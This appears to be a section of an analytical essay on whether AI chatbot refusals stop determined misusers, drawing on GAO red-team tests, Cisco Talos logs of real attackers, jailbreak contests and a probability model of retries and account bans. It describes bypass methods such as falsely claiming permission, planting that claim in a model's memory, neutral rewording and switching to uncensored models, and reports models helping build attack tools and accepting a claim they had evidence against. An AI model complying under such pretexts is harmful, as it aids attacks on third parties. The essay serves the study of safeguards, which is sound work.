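GAO's result and Anthropic's can both be accurate, partly because they concern different subjects. Anthropic's paid testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking its 2026 classifiers and found only one high-risk weakness, but those classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not conventional bombs or the electrical grid.

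### How the companies replied

Anthropic told GAO that it couldn't verify the findings, according to Mascaro, but it didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic also objected to the comparison between models. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. All four companies said they had improved their products since the spring, but the results can't show whether they did.

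Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and found only three that fell short of its current policy. According to FedScoop, GAO's Kevin Walsh described discussing more than 300 prompts with an unnamed company, quite possibly OpenAI. Its representatives said that about a third of the prompts had received harmless answers, a third had been refused, and a third had received replies that redirected the user toward something less harmful. Walsh was unimpressed because the investigators had still got what they wanted.

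OpenAI's count and GAO's finding are compatible. The three bad responses may have contained the information that mattered most, in which case the remedy is better refusals. Or the investigators may have assembled the plan largely from replies that OpenAI considered acceptable individually. In that case, checking single replies would not have stopped them, and the remedy is a monitor that follows the whole conversation. OpenAI may also define harm more narrowly than GAO does, in which case the remedy is a stricter policy.

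The account checks seem to have done little to stop the tests. After the testing ended, one company suspended the investigators' account, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, though GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. Brinsa also reports that SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, has separate moderation rules for paying customers in the US, whom it considers less risky than other users. The investigators had bought subscriptions to get higher usage limits. If a company relaxes its checks for paying customers, an attacker can avoid the stricter checks by subscribing.

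### Logs from real attackers

GAO's investigators only pretended to be attackers, but in August 2026 Cisco's Talos group published a study of logs from people who had actually used AI coding tools to write attack software, run scams or search for security flaws. The tools save these logs on the user's computer, and Talos had collected many of them. Some of the users were clearly criminals, while others may have had permission for their work.

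Talos found that users usually got the model to comply just by claiming to have permission, and found no sophisticated disguises. Many users said they owned the computers they were targeting or were taking part in a security contest. One saved a claim of permission in the model's long-term memory so that it would apply to every later session.

The operators of Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into computer systems, wrote their instructions with neutral verbs instead of openly hostile ones, and Talos found little or no sign that the models objected. This is the same kind of change as replacing "juror" with "participant", but the operation was real and compromised several targets, mainly in Southeast Asia. The operators also divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the whole plan, so the effect of the wording alone is unclear, as it is for the rewrites in *Intent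 Laundering*.

These findings seem to conflict with earlier evidence on claimed purposes. Campbell and colleagues found that student defenders got more refusals when they mentioned having permission, and in *CyberDualEval* a stated purpose made only one of the tested systems easier to misuse. The models and tasks differed, but how the logs were selected may explain much of the conflict. Talos could study only logs that people had left behind. A careful attacker may delete the logs, and a person who gives up after one refusal leaves little to find. The Talos study is strong evidence that a bare claim of permission can work on real systems. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because Talos also chose cases to illustrate the range of activity and gives no overall count of requests or refusals.

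Even in this collection, the models sometimes refused. The table compares four of the cases.

| User's aim | Skill, in Talos's judgment | What the model did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwhelm targets with internet traffic | Little understanding of programming | Built basic tools, then objected repeatedly | Basic tools, which the user struggled to repair |
| Send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses | Good with email systems, weaker at software | Objected, then withdrew the objection | A large platform with persistent faults |
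| Find flaws in websites, possibly without permission | Junior to intermediate in security, weaker at software | Refused some requests and carried out others | About 1.9 million passwords tried, none of which worked |
| Find flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram | Not rated | Refused, so the user switched models | Real break-ins, including a copied database of over 1,300 users |

In the first case, the refusals came too late. The model built the tools for a user who claimed to be testing protections for a home network, and began to object only as the user kept changing them and large numbers of devices connected. The user seemed to control nearly 2,000 internet-connected televisions. The later refusals still slowed the user somewhat because, unlike someone who could program, the user couldn't repair the tools alone and had to keep arguing with the model to get any help.

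In the bulk-email case, a single claim changed the model's response. The model first warned that the messages came close to phishing (fraudulent email that imitates a trusted sender). The user then claimed that the recipients had once been members of the service. This would have been relevant if true, but the lists carried the names of unrelated companies. The model accepted the claim anyway and added its own explanation for the names. The user had already given the model good evidence that the claim was false, so the model could have avoided this failure, unlike one caused by a convincing lie that it had no evidence against.

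In the fourth case, the user spent a long time trying to persuade one model, then switched to an uncensored model, which lacks the usual refusals and did the work quickly. Refusals slowed this person only until they switched. How much the option to switch matters in other fields depends on whether an uncensored model is good enough for the job, as it evidently was here.

Talos concludes that skill largely determines what people achieve with AI. Unskilled users got programs that technically worked but couldn't improve them much, while skilled users built far more effective systems. This is partly reassuring for the defense of ordinary computers, because the least skilled people also got the least help. But it weakens the idea that refusals provide the protection, since in most of these cases the users' own limits did more than refusals to contain the damage.

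### What ordinary users can do

The unskilled people in Talos's logs were new to programming but had plenty of practice getting AI to do work. There is less evidence on people who are new to prompting, and some of it measures something else.

Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods* reports that contestants' intuitive prompts worked as well as experts' technical ones. In a contest the university held, 52 people submitted 75 prompts that had drawn biased answers from eight AI models. Of these prompts, 53 gave reproducible results when researchers tried them on several models. The contestants used seven strategies, including assigned roles, hypothetical scenarios and a claimed research purpose.

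The word "jailbreaking" in that title is misleading. In the winning entry, models rated people with clear skin as more trustworthy than people with acne, a flaw the contestant found without having to overcome a refusal. The contest is good evidence that lay people can discover weaknesses in a model and come up with roles and hypothetical settings on their own, but not that they can obtain dangerous help after a refusal. The figure of 53 out of 75 (71%) isn't a success rate, because contestants sent in prompts that had worked and nobody counted the ones that hadn't.

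Another test suggests that some chatbots hardly slow novices. GMA's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'* describes a study from March 2026 in which researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. The testers were adults and may have written better prompts than a child would, but prompting skill makes little difference if a chatbot helps most of the time. The four chatbots GAO tested seem to have been stricter at the start, perhaps because GAO asked for more dangerous information.

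Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* argues that because ordinary persuasion works on models, many people without technical expertise might also be able to misuse them. This is plausible because most people know how to flatter someone or cite an authority. But Meincke and colleagues wrote the prompts for their persuasion experiments themselves, so they measured how models respond to good persuasion, not how often an ordinary person would think of it or persist after it failed.

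Two studies from February 2026 tested novices on biology tasks. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers recruited ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, who worked on written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computing tasks. All described themselves as novices in biology, but some had experience writing prompts or testing language models.

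*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an experiment in a real laboratory. The participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the techniques involved. The researchers gave everyone a four-hour course on using language models, including advice on writing prompts, before randomly assigning them to groups.

The course makes sense in a study of how much AI can help a beginner in biology, since clumsy prompting might otherwise hide what the models can do. But the juror argument treats novices in biology and novices in prompting as the same people, and these participants were new to the laboratory but had some training in prompting. The researchers also paid them by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, which gave them a reason to keep working that a curious stranger wouldn't have. Even if one of these participants gets past a refusal,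 someone new to both biology and prompting might not.

Getting an answer is also only part of the work. In SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), experts say that a biological attack would still take significant expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions. Other kinds of violence may take much less expertise. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. It also reports that users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with the help of Anthropic's model. A person who already has a gun may need only a plan, whereas building a missile takes engineering skill and materials that a chatbot can't supply.

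### The arithmetic of trying again

Persistent users can get past a guardrail that stops most single attempts. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 5%, one attempt will probably fail, but 20 attempts give a 64% chance of success. With no limit on attempts, success is practically certain. According to The Next Web, Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, believes no model can fully withstand a sufficiently persistent user. She bases this on tests in which attacks over several messages succeeded 8 to 88% of the time, depending on the model.

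Real success rates per attempt can be higher than 5%. At a 2023 contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, about 2,200 people attacked eight models, and 15.5% of their conversations succeeded, according to Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024). At that rate, five attempts would give a 57% chance of success. A patient user can succeed at much lower rates. OpenAI's count of three bad responses in 325 is a failure rate of 0.9%, and someone who sent 325 messages at that rate would have a 95% chance of getting at least one bad response.

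Bans change the result. Suppose that after each failed attempt the company bans the account with probability *q*. An attempt can then end in three ways: it succeeds, it fails and leads to a ban, or it fails and leaves the user free to try again. A user in the last situation is back at the start, with the same chance of eventual success, *S*. So

*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*S*,

which gives

*S* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

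With *p* at 5% and *q* at 10%, *S* is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095), or 34%. The risk of a ban after each failure cuts the chance of success from near certainty to about one in three, even though the guardrail is no better at blocking any single message.

The same formula applies to people who give up, because it doesn't depend on who ends the attempts. A user with a 10% chance of losing interest after each failure also succeeds 34% of the time. The next table keeps *p* at 5%.

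| Chance that a failed attempt is the last | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 0% (never gives up, no bans) | 100% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% (stops after one refusal) | 5% |

Here, a determined actor is someone who is unlikely to stop after a refusal. Refusals alone stop people who would give up after a few failures. To stop determined actors, the company has to respond to their repeated attempts as well as refuse each request. A ban, for example, makes them more likely to stop even if they want to continue.

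The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to work, but people learn from refusals, and GAO's investigators adapted each message to the last reply. Learning raises *p* over time and makes success more likely. But an average of 5% can include requests that never work. If half of all requests have a 10% chance per attempt and the other half have none, the average chance of success within 20 attempts falls from 64% to 44%.

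The 34% chance of success also assumes that a banned user never opens a new account. With three accounts in a row, the chance rises to 72%. Identity checks therefore matter a good deal, since a ban does little to stop a user who needs only a new email address to return.

The result also depends heavily on how strong the guardrail is. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, a user who faces the same 10% risk of a ban still succeeds 91% of the time, usually before the company has seen more than one failure. Bans can multiply a guardrail's effect only if the guardrail is already strong. If one neutral word is enough to get an answer, the first three premises of the juror argument may hold, but the company will have almost no failed attempts to notice, and novices won't lose much time.

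### Is delay worth anything?

Refusals may slow attackers even when the information they want is public. The information in the four attack plans wasn't new, according to GAO, but the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. That comparison is an estimate, since all four tests used AI and nobody timed a group working without it. If it is roughly right, a refusal that holds would force an attacker back to methods that take weeks longer.

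In those weeks the person may lose interest, make a mistake or attract attention. This seems most likely for people who act on impulse and least likely for an organized group. None of the studies here followed people after a refusal to find out how many dropped their plans, so any estimate of this benefit is a guess.

Failed attempts can also alert the company, as they did when experts attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards. OpenAI claims to have made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). It's unclear from this number how many of the people referred were dangerous or whether the police prevented anything. Still, a referral can affect someone who would have ignored refusals.

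The counterargument is that the delay is often too short and the detection too late. Someone who has planned an attack for months won't care about losing 12 hours. In GAO's tests, the company that suspended an account did so after the investigators already had their plan. The user in Talos's first case likewise had working tools before the model objected.

Refusals can make detection harder. The Telegram attacker left a model that refused for one that didn't. When people run an uncensored model on their own computers, no company sees the prompts, so no company can ban them or call the police. A company that wants to catch attackers might therefore prefer some of them to stay and keep trying. That would be reckless if each attempt had a good chance of success, but with a strong classifier, the attempts may be more useful to the company than to the attacker.

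Which of these arguments is stronger depends on the subject. For biological weapons, the laboratory work is difficult, the classifiers are strong and an attacker needs many correct answers, so refusals can delay the attacker and there is time for detection. Most of the computer crime in Talos's logs is at the other extreme, because the work went quickly, a sentence claiming permission was often enough to get a model's help, and attackers could use another model when one refused.

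GAO's bomb and grid plans are somewhere between the two. The chatbots refused at first, which would have put off someone with a passing impulse, and published tricks didn't work. But a few hours of conversation got past the safeguards. A company could use those hours to link the refusals in a conversation and act while the user is still trying. If the chatbot in question was ChatGPT and it refused a third of some 300 prompts, OpenAI had about a hundred refusals to act on.
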